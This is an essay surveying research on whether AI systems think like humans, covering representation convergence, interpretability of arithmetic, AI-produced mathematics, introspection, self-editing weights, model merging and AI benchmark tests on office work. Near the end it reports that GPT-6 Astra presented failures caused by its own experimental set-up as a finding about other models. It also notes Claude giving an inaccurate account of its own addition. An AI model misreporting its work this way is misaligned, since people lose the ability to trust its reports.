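Larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 40 layers allow 1,600, so the larger pair has many more chances of a lucky score. To measure how much luck could contribute, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their images, and counted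 only agreement above the level found with the shuffled captions.

After this correction, measures of the overall arrangement showed little sign of convergence. The models still placed the same items near each other, but not at the same distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compared 204 pairs of models and similarly found that agreement between models weakened as the test required the similarities between items to match more closely.

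Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubted that matching neighbours showed much either. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, two models may choose the same car as a neighbour because there are hardly any other cars. In a collection of millions, the vision model can reasonably choose a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model, just as reasonably, chooses a caption that names the same make. Agreement fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million items, but stayed steady if the number of neighbours grew in proportion. This suggests that the models share broad categories but arrange things differently within them. Koepke and colleagues also found that, among the newest language models, better ones no longer agreed more with vision models.

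Poor captions may explain that last result. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models using pictures with detailed captions that people had written. Models that did better on a broad exam again agreed more with a vision model (correlation 0.66). Cutting the captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so clean captions seem to matter more than long ones. But scores on a test of mathematical reasoning had no significant relation to agreement, so the models may be converging more on what things are like than on how to reason about them.

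These are the main scores, all for the ten nearest neighbours:

| Comparison | Items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1,024 | 0.01 |
| Language and vision, Huh and colleagues | 1,024 | up to 0.16 |
| Language and vision, Koepke and colleagues | 1,024 | 0.135 |
| Language and vision, Koepke and colleagues | 15 million | 0.008 |
| Language and vision with better captions, Herbst and colleagues | 1,024 | above 0.3 |
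| Two vision models or two language models, Herbst and colleagues | 1,024 | about 0.5 |

Better captions roughly doubled the agreement, but Herbst and colleagues also used small collections, so they have not answered the objection about detail.

It is unclear whether larger models will close the gap. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that, for one family of training methods, models of pictures and models of text will learn the same representation, apart from a rotation. The proof assumes that the pictures and text portray the same world and that training pairs those showing the same state of it. Real data often don't fit these assumptions. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is very hard to convey in a photograph. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*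 (2026), by Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, concludes that the mismatch comes from the data, so greater scale will not remove it. This conclusion is compatible with the theorem, which covers only the case where the two kinds of data match.

Measures of similarity also cannot settle what a representation is about, according to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026). If every wolf in a set of photographs is standing in snow, and every caption about a wolf mentions winter, one model could be tracking wolves and the other snow, and their representations would still have the same neighbours.

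### Comparisons with brains and behaviour

Two networks could agree with each other and both differ from people. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that the structure shared by vision and language models reflects some of the subtle distinctions people make. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives predictions about the brain from the Platonic hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared model of reality. If brains have also arrived at this model, larger networks should resemble brains more, as should networks trained on more tasks or on more than one kind of data.

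To compare a vision model with a brain, researchers show both the same pictures and check how well the numbers inside the model predict the recorded brain activity. In 2025 Joséphine Raugel and colleagues compared versions of one vision model that differed in size, amount of training and type of training image, and found that all three affected the match. The largest versions, trained on the kinds of scene people see, matched the brain best, ahead of versions trained on satellite or microscope images. This supports the prediction about size but also suggests that networks become more like us partly because we train them on images of our surroundings.

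Other studies found that stronger vision models had become less human-like. In 2022 Thomas Fel and colleagues compared the parts of a picture that people relied on to recognise an object with the parts that 84 networks relied on. More accurate networks tended to match people less. The following year Drew Linsley and colleagues, including Fel, reported that as networks reached and passed human accuracy, they became worse at predicting activity in the part of a monkey's brain that helps it recognise objects.

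Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf compared more than 600 networks with primates in 2024. As the networks got larger, their behaviour kept becoming more like that of primates, but their match with recorded brain activity levelled off.

One explanation is that networks get better at recognising objects by using the features that brains use, but only up to a point, after which they gain more from patterns that people don't notice. But high accuracy doesn't seem to require relying on those patterns. Fel and colleagues also trained networks to rely on the same parts of a picture as people, and these networks became more human-like without becoming less accurate. There seem to be several good ways to recognise a dog, and training helps determine which one a network learns.

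### How a network does sums

Arithmetic was Minsky's best example of an idea that all minds would share, and researchers have worked out in detail how some networks do it. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues described a small network that had learned clock arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours. The method is easier to follow on an ordinary clock, with the earlier example of 9 + 5 = 2. A person would count on from nine, or add the numbers and take away 12. The network turns the numbers into angles:

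1. Each hour is 30° of the clock face, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are 0 and −1 for 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 5.
2. It multiplies these numbers to get the cosine and sine of the two angles added together. The cosine is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These belong to an angle of 60°, because 270° + 150° is a full turn plus 60°.
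3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of its distance from 60°. The answer 2 is exactly at 60° and scores 1, while 1 and 3 are each 30° away and score 0.87.

The right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours, so the network repeats the process on clocks that turn at other speeds. If an hour is 150° instead of 30°, 9 becomes 270° (after three full turns) and 5 becomes 30° (after two). They add up to 300°, which is the position of 2 on this clock. But 1 and 3 are now 150° away from 2 and score −0.87. When the network adds the scores from both clocks, the answer 2 gets a total of 2, its neighbours get 0, and no other answer gets more than 1. Nanda's network used five clocks.

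The network does real arithmetic, as Minsky would expect, but its method is clearly different from ours because it adds hours by multiplying cosines. People can still understand the method, since it uses only school trigonometry.

Networks don't always converge on one method for this task either. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in a network's design or starting settings could lead it to average the two positions on the clock instead of multiplying, and that some networks used several methods at once.

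In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three language models use a related method to add. The models arrange numbers along a helix, whose turns act like the clocks in the small network.

Also in 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Two processes run in parallel. One estimates that the total is roughly 88 to 97. The other uses only the last digits to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Only one number between 88 and 97 ends in 5, so the answer is 95. The model also uses the last-digit process in quite different settings, such as working out the year of a journal article from its volume number, so the process is more than a memorised answer to one sum.

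When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schoolbooks: adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Nothing in the recorded activity matched that method. Claude had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but it had learned to add by practising predicting text. A model's explanation of its thinking can therefore sound much more human than the thinking is.

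People aren't always reliable about explaining their own reasoning either. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason. People can also estimate a total and check its last digit, as someone might with a restaurant bill. Claude's method of addition differs from the human one mainly in that it does both at once and never carries a digit.

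### What kind of mathematics AI produces

Arithmetic is a small part of mathematics, and in 2026 AI systems began to solve famous open problems. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 of these problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of problems fully solved at 63%, with special cases solved for another 27%.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed open problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues put the share in OpenAI's release at 21% (78 of 372), though the two counts overlap. If machines did mathematics as chess engines play chess, by examining huge numbers of possibilities, their share might be expected to be higher than the human one, because a single exception disproves a claim about all numbers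 and a fast computer can sometimes find one without much insight.

This is good evidence against one simple picture of machine mathematics. It is weaker evidence about how the systems found their results, since both counterexamples and general proofs can come from either deep theory or a long search. The ideas in the proofs are better evidence of that, and so far mathematicians have recognised many of them.

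*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) includes a reaction from Roman Sauer, who has a favourite trick of replacing a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, another branch of mathematics. Sauer found this trick, and two papers based on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer called the solutions deeply creative, but human mathematicians already used their central device.

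Another result in the release concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on a single line. OpenAI's model proved that there are none in a large part of the region where they might have been. Leech and colleagues report that the paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes, and describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Although the ingredients were familiar, the result was unexpected. The number theorist Frank Calegari, whom they also quote, said nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without proving the hypothesis itself.

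The model departed further from human practice when it proved that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. The answer for whole numbers had been known since 1970, but the question for fractions had stayed open because nobody could define the whole numbers among the fractions in a suitable way. The model's proof does not use such a definition.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that the 372 papers contain "clever new ideas" and expects mathematicians to use them in all sorts of ways once they understand them. If so, the ideas are new to people, but people can learn them, as grandmasters learned chess concepts from AlphaZero.

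Length is a more serious obstacle to understanding. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Pagel notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) that the formal proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Reading one line every five seconds for eight hours a day would take about eight years. But formal proofs spell out many steps that mathematicians normally skip, so their length doesn't show that the thinking behind them is unlike ours.

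On this evidence, AI mathematics looks mostly like the work of a human mathematician who has read everything, which would be a difference of degree. This judgment is early, since most of the reactions date from the first few days, and Nicholas Williams, a contributor to Proofs and Prompts, expects that digesting the papers will take a while. It may also be skewed, because people tend to recognise the parts of a proof that they already know.

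### Systems that learned without human examples

A model trained on human writing would resemble people even if minds in general had little in common. Two pupils of the same teacher may solve a problem in the same way even when there are other ways to solve it. Photographs also reflect human habits, because people choose what to photograph and usually put it in the middle of the frame. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that trying to imitate human performance could itself lead AI to human-like representations, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also restrict their hypothesis to systems that do many tasks, since a system with one narrow job might do better with a shortcut.

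Programs that learn a game by playing against themselves provide a cleaner test. AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind announced in 2017, started with only the rules of Go. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, and later dropped some of them for variations of its own. Human beginners learn in their first lessons about *ladders*, long chases in which one player threatens to capture the other's stones at every move, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only much later in its training.

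In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues looked for human concepts inside AlphaZero, which learned chess in the same way. They found that its internal activity tracked many of them, including whether a player's king is safe. This supports Minsky, though the researchers were mostly looking for concepts that people had already named.

Go programs can also miss dangers that seem obvious to people. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program that had learned mostly by playing itself and could normally beat any human. He used a weakness that another program had found. KataGo would build a ring of stones and fail to respond while Pelrine slowly surrounded it, a danger that ordinary players would notice. Until someone tried such positions, KataGo had seemed to have a better but otherwise similar understanding to people's of when stones were in danger.

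Tests outside games give less clear evidence. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) studies models that learn to predict how a scene will change. In several pairs of models, a simple conversion allowed one to plan with the other's representations, but the result depended on how the models were built. The models used no human text, but they relied on a vision network trained on photographs, which reflect human choices about what to look at.

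Networks and brains can also be compared on navigation, which involves neither text nor photographs. Rats have *grid cells*, neurons that fire at regularly spaced points as the animal moves. In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a network to keep track of its position and found that some of its units developed similar grids, apparent evidence of convergence. In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues trained thousands of networks on the same kind of task. Nearly all of them learned to keep track of position, but very few developed grids unless the researchers made particular choices that favoured them. A system that navigates probably needs to know where it is, but it evidently doesn't need to represent its position with grids as rats do.

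## What might a faculty with no human counterpart look like?

Bostrom argued that there could be abilities no human has in any form, by analogy with abilities that some people lack. People with face blindness can see well and may be highly intelligent, but they struggle to recognise close friends by their faces. People born with amusia hear normally but can't recognise a familiar tune. Bostrom concluded that such talents need specialised circuits as well as general intelligence, so other talents could depend on circuits that no human happens to have.

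Language is the most important human example. Without it, people could not have built up law, history or science, however clever each was. Bostrom thought that a mind would be a quality superintelligence if it had new systems as valuable to it as language is to us. *Superintelligence 5* mentions that machines could also have dedicated software, comparable to human vision, for subjects where people have to rely on slow general reasoning.

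General reasoning can often make up for a missing system, though. Face-blind people recognise friends by their voice, hair or walk. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three people whose brain injuries had destroyed most of their grammar. They could no longer reliably tell "the man killed the lion" from "the lion killed the man", but they could still do arithmetic, including sums with brackets. This suggests that losing a system can impair people less than Bostrom's argument implies. It doesn't show that anyone could learn arithmetic without language, because all three had learned it while their language was intact.

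Making up for a missing system can also be extremely slow. If someone had to find the edges in a million-pixel photograph by calculation, doing ten sums per pixel at one sum a second, a single picture would take nearly four months, which is far too slow for a task like catching a ball. The person would also need to know that edges were worth looking for, whereas a sense draws attention to things its owner had no reason to calculate.

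The analogy is also weak because it shows that people lose something when they lack a normal human system, but not that there are useful systems left to add. A car is worse without brakes, but it doesn't follow that a fourth pedal would improve it. The case for unrealised talents therefore depends on specific proposals.

### A sense for code

The most detailed proposal is a "codic" sense, which would perceive the structure of computer programs as vision perceives edges and objects. *What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000) describes how people read code line by line, working out what each part should do and inferring what the whole does. In a long program they lose track and have to reason from their memory of what the parts were for. A mind with a codic sense would see all the code at once, up to the limits of its working memory.

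A sense for code would notice simple features first, just as people see a sharp edge before they think about what a knife is for. One such feature might be an instruction that uses a stored value without checking that the value exists, a common cause of crashes. Yudkowsky suggested running each line on a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones to build an image of what the line does. The sense would perceive code, but writing code would be a separate skill.

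A useful sense also has to ignore some variation, such as changes in lighting. In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky illustrates this with an example from the psychologist Roger Shepard. The colours of natural surfaces vary in five to seven independent ways, but human eyes have only three types of colour receptor, so some different surfaces look identical. Natural light varies in three ways: from light to dark, yellow to blue and red to green. Three types of receptor are just enough to correct for these changes, which is why a tomato looks red both at noon and at sunset.

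Similarly, a codic sense should recognise one method in two different programs. In the Fibonacci sequence (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...), each number is the sum of the previous two. One program keeps adding the last two numbers. Another finds each number by calling itself on the two before it, and repeats that work every time. To reach 832,040, the first does 29 additions, while the second calls itself about 2.7 million times. A good codic sense would show that both programs calculate the same thing and that the second is much slower.

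Code is harder to simplify than a visual scene. One square foot of wall is much like the next, but changing a single character can make a program do something else. Turing's work also implies that no method can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they do the same thing. Yudkowsky answers that vision works only on the orderly images found in the world, not on every possible image. A codic sense would likewise need to handle only the kinds of program that people and machines write. It would probably have its own illusions, as when a harmful program is written to look harmless.

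Human programmers seem to manage without such a sense. In 2020 Anna Ivanova and colleagues scanned people's brains as they read code, and found activity mainly in regions that deal with many kinds of difficult problem. Language models process all the text of a program in parallel, which is part of what Yudkowsky described, but they process novels the same way, so this isn't a special sense for code. A model would provide better evidence of such a sense if it represented the two Fibonacci programs as nearly the same, and a version with a one-character mistake as clearly different.

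No unaided human could take in a million lines of code at a glance, but experienced programmers can see at once how a short program works. Kasparov, in Yudkowsky's example, similarly built powerful chess concepts on top of ordinary vision. If the comparison with vision is exact, as Yudkowsky meant it to be, then a human faculty is a good description of the codic sense, and the difference between them is one of means.

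### Inspecting and repairing oneself

Yudkowsky points out that people can remember a birthday party but not their hippocampus storing the memory. He suggests that other minds might observe such processes in themselves and change them deliberately.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models could observe their own processing. Lindsey recorded the activity that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produced in a model. He later added that activity while the model was doing something else and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes answered correctly that it had noticed something to do with shouting. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

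It is easier for a model to notice that something is odd than to know that someone has altered its internal activity. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) pushed four models towards a concept using only the text of the prompt. The models often reported this as tampering with their internal activity, so they may have been responding to anything unusual rather than to tampering specifically. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's processing of one sentence out of nine. The model identified the disturbed sentence 89.6% of the time when the disturbance was at the first layer, but only 37.7% of the time when it was at the seventh. A simple classifier could find the sentence fairly often even in an untrained network, which suggests that the task may need little self-knowledge.

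Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) found that eight smaller models did no better than chance at saying whether anyone had altered their processing. Yet a simple classifier could detect the changes from the models' activity, and a model trained to report such changes did so almost perfectly. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), however, reports that leading models know things about their own behaviour that an outside observer could not infer, and *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports a disturbance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed overall. People's knowledge of their own minds is patchy too, so introspection in current models is at most an uneven version of a human faculty.

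The ability to change one's own workings is a stronger candidate. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a 27-billion-parameter model could write code to read and change its own *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. The model could run itself up to 20 times to test the results, but could not use any normal training method. Many of its answers to mathematics problems were failing because it never stopped reasoning.

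In one session the model compared its internal activity during 20 finished answers and 20 unfinished ones. It found a direction in which the two groups differed and slightly weakened that direction in an early layer, which raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. Its best edit, in a later session, changed one setting throughout the network and raised accuracy by 6.6 points. In five of the first eight sessions under the later rules, it withdrew its edit and stayed as it was.

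Fan and colleagues also overwrote a small part of a copy with random numbers, after which the copy solved nothing. The undamaged model found a weight 1,397 times the typical size for its matrix and capped the extreme values, which raised the copy's score to 33%, compared with the original's 58.5%. Capping only the faulty matrix would have raised it to 55%. Smaller models in the same family did much worse. One made no changes and two broke themselves, though one of these eventually withdrew its edits.

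No human can deliberately reset individual synapses, but the model measured, made a change and tested it, as an engineer would with any faulty network. Debugging describes this well, and on that description we would even expect less capable models to make random changes and cause damage. So the difference is one of means, in that the model has unusually good access to what it is repairing.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a less direct approach, in which a model writes its own training material and instructions for learning from it. This is closer to a student choosing what to practise. A mind that could feel a fault in itself and correct it without writing code would be a better candidate for a difference in kind from human minds, but nobody has built one.

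### Copying a mind

A model can be copied with all its skills, whereas getting a second surgeon means waiting for another person to train. A model with 27 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fits in a 54-gigabyte file. Companies already routinely run many copies of the same model to serve different users.

Humans cannot copy themselves, and no human faculty describes copying well, so it meets both parts of the test for a difference of kind. But it is not a faculty, because it is something people do to the file rather than a way of thinking. A surgeon would not gain a new mental ability if a thousand duplicates of her appeared. The duplicates would also share her blind spots, so they would be less useful for checking one another's work than a thousand surgeons who had trained separately. Copying matters mainly because of what the copies can do afterwards.

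### Merging what copies have learned

Yudkowsky expected advanced AI systems to share thoughts, memories and skills without first putting them into words. He suggested that the sharp distinction between a group and an individual might be peculiar to humans. Engineers can already combine what separate copies of a network have learned.

Suppose that a café's program estimates bills from two stored prices, which it adjusts as it learns. Both start at £1, but tea really costs £2 and cake £3. The café opens two branches and gives each a copy. Customers at branch A buy only tea, and those at branch B buy only cake:

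| Program | Tea | Cake | Estimate for one of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | £1 | £1 | £2 |
| Copy A | £2 | £1 | £3 |
| Copy B | £1 | £3 | £4 |
| Average of A and B | £1.50 | £2 | £3.50 |
| Starting prices plus both changes | £2 | £3 | £5 |

Averaging the two copies' stored numbers, called *weight averaging*, gives a program that is better than the original on both items, but its prices are only halfway to the right ones. Adding both copies' changes to the starting prices gets both prices right, although neither copy ever saw a customer buy both items. *USA* (2026), a paper on preparing models for merging, explains that engineers can add, subtract or scale these changes. In real networks, learning two skills often changes the same weights, so adding the changes together can damage both skills.

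Copies can also pool their learning as they go, which engineers call *gradient sharing*. A gradient is the direction in which to adjust each of a network's numbers to reduce its error. Suppose that in the first round, copy A learns that its price for tea is £1 too low, and copy B learns that its price for cake is £2 too low. If each proposes correcting half its error, the proposals are 50p more for tea and £1 more for cake. The copies average these, counting no change as zero, so both add 25p to tea and 50p to cake. After ten rounds, both have tea at about £1.94 and cake at about £2.89, close to the correct prices of £2 and £3. Companies train large language models in much the same way, with many copies working on different text.

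Weight averaging works best when the copies have a common starting point. Suppose another café's program stores the price of cake first and tea second, so it holds £3 and £2 where the first program holds £2 and £3. Both programs work, but averaging them gives £2.50 for both items. Networks with different starting points usually have the same problem on a much larger scale, because the same weight has a different function in each.

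Human brains have this problem too. Nobody could match each of one brain's 100 trillion synapses with a counterpart in another brain, even an identical twin's. Nor can anyone measure the strength of every synapse or set it to a chosen value. People couldn't share gradients by talking either. In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated that speech carries about 39 bits of information a second. At that rate, sending one bit for every synapse would take about 80,000 years.

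The closest human faculty to merging is teaching, but a teacher has to know what to pass on, and the pupil has to learn it again. With merging, a thousand copies of a network could each work for a year, and one network could end up with much of what they had all learned, including things nobody had put into words. Merging also has limits that the comparison with teaching wouldn't lead us to expect. The result depends on a common starting point, and two useful lessons can ruin each other when added together.

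Merging can count as a faculty even though engineers do it rather than the models. People don't choose how their brains store memories either, and memory is still a faculty. A better objection is that the merged network may have only ordinary skills, such as pricing both tea and cake. Even so, it learned them in a way that no human learns. Merging therefore passes the test as a different kind of learning, though not necessarily as a different kind of thinking.

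### Seeing thousands of dimensions

A scientist who measures a thousand things about each patient can't see all the results in one picture. A chart shows two or three measurements clearly, and statistical summaries can hide patterns. Suppose that patients get ill only when a particular combination of four measurements occurs, and that knowing any three of the four doesn't help predict the illness. There are about 41 billion possible sets of four, and a person checking one a second for eight hours a day would need nearly 4,000 years to get through them.

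A mind that perceived all thousand measurements together might notice the pattern the way people notice a face. This would be useful for studying genes, climate or power grids. Current networks do part of this. The larger model that Rubin and colleagues tested represents each piece of text with 5,120 numbers, and image networks find faint combinations of features that doctors had missed. But networks do poorly on patterns like the one in this example, because they learn by following partial clues and this pattern has none.

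People already perceive data with a great many dimensions when the brain effortlessly turns the signals from a million fibres in each optic nerve into a scene. They can't do this when the numbers don't form a picture. A machine that could would still be perceiving, and if people could also see the pattern once someone redrew the data, the machine would differ from them only in its means. It would have a different kind of faculty only if no redrawing or training helped people see the pattern, and nobody has shown that for any real data.

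### Is different the same as better?

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, accepts that machines will have ways of thinking that don't exist in nature. He compares them to aircraft, which fly with fixed wings and propellers that no bird has. But he denies that this will make them superior overall. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, and that squirrels beat people at remembering where they buried thousands of acorns. Kelly thinks every mind has to trade some abilities for others, so AI will be "extra-human" rather than superhuman.

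Kelly is right that there is no neutral way to rank two minds if each does better at something, but one can still be better at everything that matters for a given purpose. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a published reply, concedes that no mind can be best at everything but argues that many human trade-offs come from biology, such as the energy that brain cells use and the need to keep them large enough to avoid firing at random. It also points out that people who are better at one mental task tend to be better at others, which would be surprising if improving one ability usually made another worse.

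Kelly compares a general mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many things but none very well. The blades are small because they all have to fit into one handle, but a computer can store a full-sized chess engine beside a full-sized translator and run either one as needed. The reply makes a similar point about machines that could switch ways of thinking on and off. Trade-offs would remain, because storage and computing time cost money, but they wouldn't have to be the ones that limit brains. So although Kelly's argument works against the idea of a single scale of intelligence, it doesn't show that humans are close to the best possible balance of abilities.

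Kelly's view doesn't support completeness either. If minds differ in type, as he says, the human type is one of many, whether or not any other is better.

### Can people describe what they lack?

Any faculty people can describe may be partly based on human ones. Yudkowsky based the codic sense on vision, and self-repair resembles debugging. If people can invent new faculties only by extending their own, their proposals will make other minds look more familiar than they are. People might have no words for a faculty that had nothing in common with theirs.

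People can describe what an ability achieves without having it or knowing how it works. People without writing who watched foreign traders exchange marked clay tablets might notice that a trader who received one knew how many sheep were coming, although nobody had spoken. They could work out who had this ability, and test whether it still worked at a distance or in the dark, long before they understood reading. Evaluators could study a machine's unfamiliar faculty in the same way.

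Researchers also don't have to start from a human faculty. Merging came from doing arithmetic on weights, and subliminal learning turned up in experiments on what models pass on to one another. Experiments like these are a better place to look than the imagination. The worry is a good reason to expect the list of proposals to be incomplete, but not to think there is nothing to find.

### Limits on every mind

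Some limits would apply to any mind, whatever its faculties. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow until they ruin the forecast. Suppose an error doubles every day and a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 100%. A mind that starts with an error of one part in a million can forecast for about 20 days. Measurements a thousand times more precise would add only ten days. A better mind could still predict averages, such as how wet winters usually are, or change the system instead of predicting it.

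Limited evidence also restricts what a mind can infer. After 100 tosses of a coin that may be biased, the usual estimate of its chance of landing heads has a typical error of about five percentage points. Halving the error takes 400 tosses, and clever thinking about the first 100 can't replace the other 300 without other information about the coin. Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems that need experiments. Many experiments in biology take months or years because cells take that long to grow.

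Mathematicians can sometimes prove how much work a task requires. Five cards, for example, can be in any of 120 orders. If someone sorts them by comparing two at a time, each comparison has two possible results, so six comparisons can distinguish only 64 orders, and it takes at least seven to be sure of sorting them. For a million cards, the minimum is about 18.5 million comparisons. A commenter on the reply to Kelly cites this kind of limit as an obstacle for superintelligence. But such a proof applies only to the methods it covers. This one covers sorting by comparison, and sorting numbered cards into piles by their digits can avoid the limit.

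A much harder example is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Most of the work of training and running neural networks is matrix multiplication. The school method for two tables with n rows and n columns takes about n³ steps. Researchers had found methods that needed only about n^2.37 steps for very large tables, and many expected the lowest possible number to be about n². *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes an AI-generated proof that OpenAI released in November 2026. According to OpenAI, the proof shows that the true figure is about n^2.25 and that no method can do better as the tables grow.

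For tables with 10,000 rows, ignoring the constant factors that these formulas leave out, the school method takes about a trillion steps and the best possible method about a billion. At one step a second, these would take about 32,000 years and 32 years. According to Maier, OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since independently proved that it works. The November paper added a proof that no faster method is possible. A machine could carry out the steps far faster than a person, but no new faculty would let it reduce the exponent below 2.25.

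## What changes if human level is not the endpoint?

The limits on matrix multiplication don't depend on human ability, so there is no special reason for machines to stop improving at the human level. Many people who accept this still think of human level as a stage that AI must pass through. In this *linear model* of intelligence, every mind has a place on a single scale, and AI moves up it from narrow AI, which does one kind of task, to AGI, which matches humans, and then to superintelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected narrow AI to broaden gradually until it had several ways of approaching each problem, as people do. Bostrom's book describes a system that catches up with a single human, then with all of humanity combined, and then far surpasses both.

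If this is right, people will get a warning, because systems that work much like an ordinary colleague will appear before any that far surpass us. The philosopher Susan Schneider thinks this stage may never come, so anyone waiting for it could be caught off guard.

### Passing human level without resembling a human

Schneider calls today's chatbots *savant systems* because they far exceed people at some things and struggle with others that most adults find easy. To match a normal person at everything, they would have to get worse at what they do best. Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on this with *strange intelligence*, whose strengths and failures do not follow the human pattern. They contrast it with *familiar intelligence*, which can be familiar in its outward behavior or its inner workings. When Claude explained how it added 36 and 59, the explanation was outwardly familiar, but the process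 it had used was less familiar.

Suppose that people score 100 in mathematics, programming and judgement. An AI system starts with 160, 40 and 10, and each score doubles every year:

| Year | Mathematics | Programming | Judgement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| 1 | 320 | 80 | 20 | 140 |
| 2 | 640 | 160 | 40 | 280 |
| 3 | 1,280 | 320 | 80 | 560 |
| 4 | 2,560 | 640 | 160 | 1,120 |

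The average passes 100 during the first year, when the system's judgement is still about a seventh of a person's. Its judgement reaches the human level in the fourth year, when its mathematics is already 16 times better than ours. It never resembles a person. Real abilities don't all improve at the same rate, and developers could narrow the gaps by working on the weaknesses, but the system would become humanlike only if its mathematics also got worse.

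Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to the average itself because someone has to choose the weights. If judgement counted for 80% and the other two for 10% each, the same system would pass 100 in the second year instead of the first. They think every such weighting is arbitrary and that there is therefore no fact about when a machine reaches human level overall.

The psychologist Howard Gardner holds the view that people have many separate intellectual skills. The general factors in human and AI test scores seem to count against this. But if every model were superb at mathematics and poor at judgement, a single number could rank them perfectly. That ranking would not be evidence that any of them was like a person. A single scale may therefore work fairly well for comparing models with each other but badly for comparing a model with a human.

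The linear model also supports a well-known argument that AI will improve explosively once it passes human level, because designing AI is one of the things humans do. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay from 2018, objects that Bostrom switches between meanings of intelligence in making this argument. He starts from a wide range of human abilities, but his growth equation needs a single quantity. A commenter replied that an AI could improve several abilities at once. The reply seems right, but it makes human level less important, because a system that was very good at AI research could speed up that research even if it was very bad at graphic design.

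### Record mathematics and failed office work

FrontierMath's revised Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. According to the newsletter Latent Space, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it in September 2026. Epoch AI then tested the model on much more ordinary problems from Epoch's own office work.

*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a test in which six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders checked the results against the standards Epoch AI applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had handed it in. They warn that 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, since the models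 may have met the easier requirements first.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models instead of a mistake in its own set-up. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's charts to copy, but its own chart was too cluttered to read easily.

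*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six models, including newer ones. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

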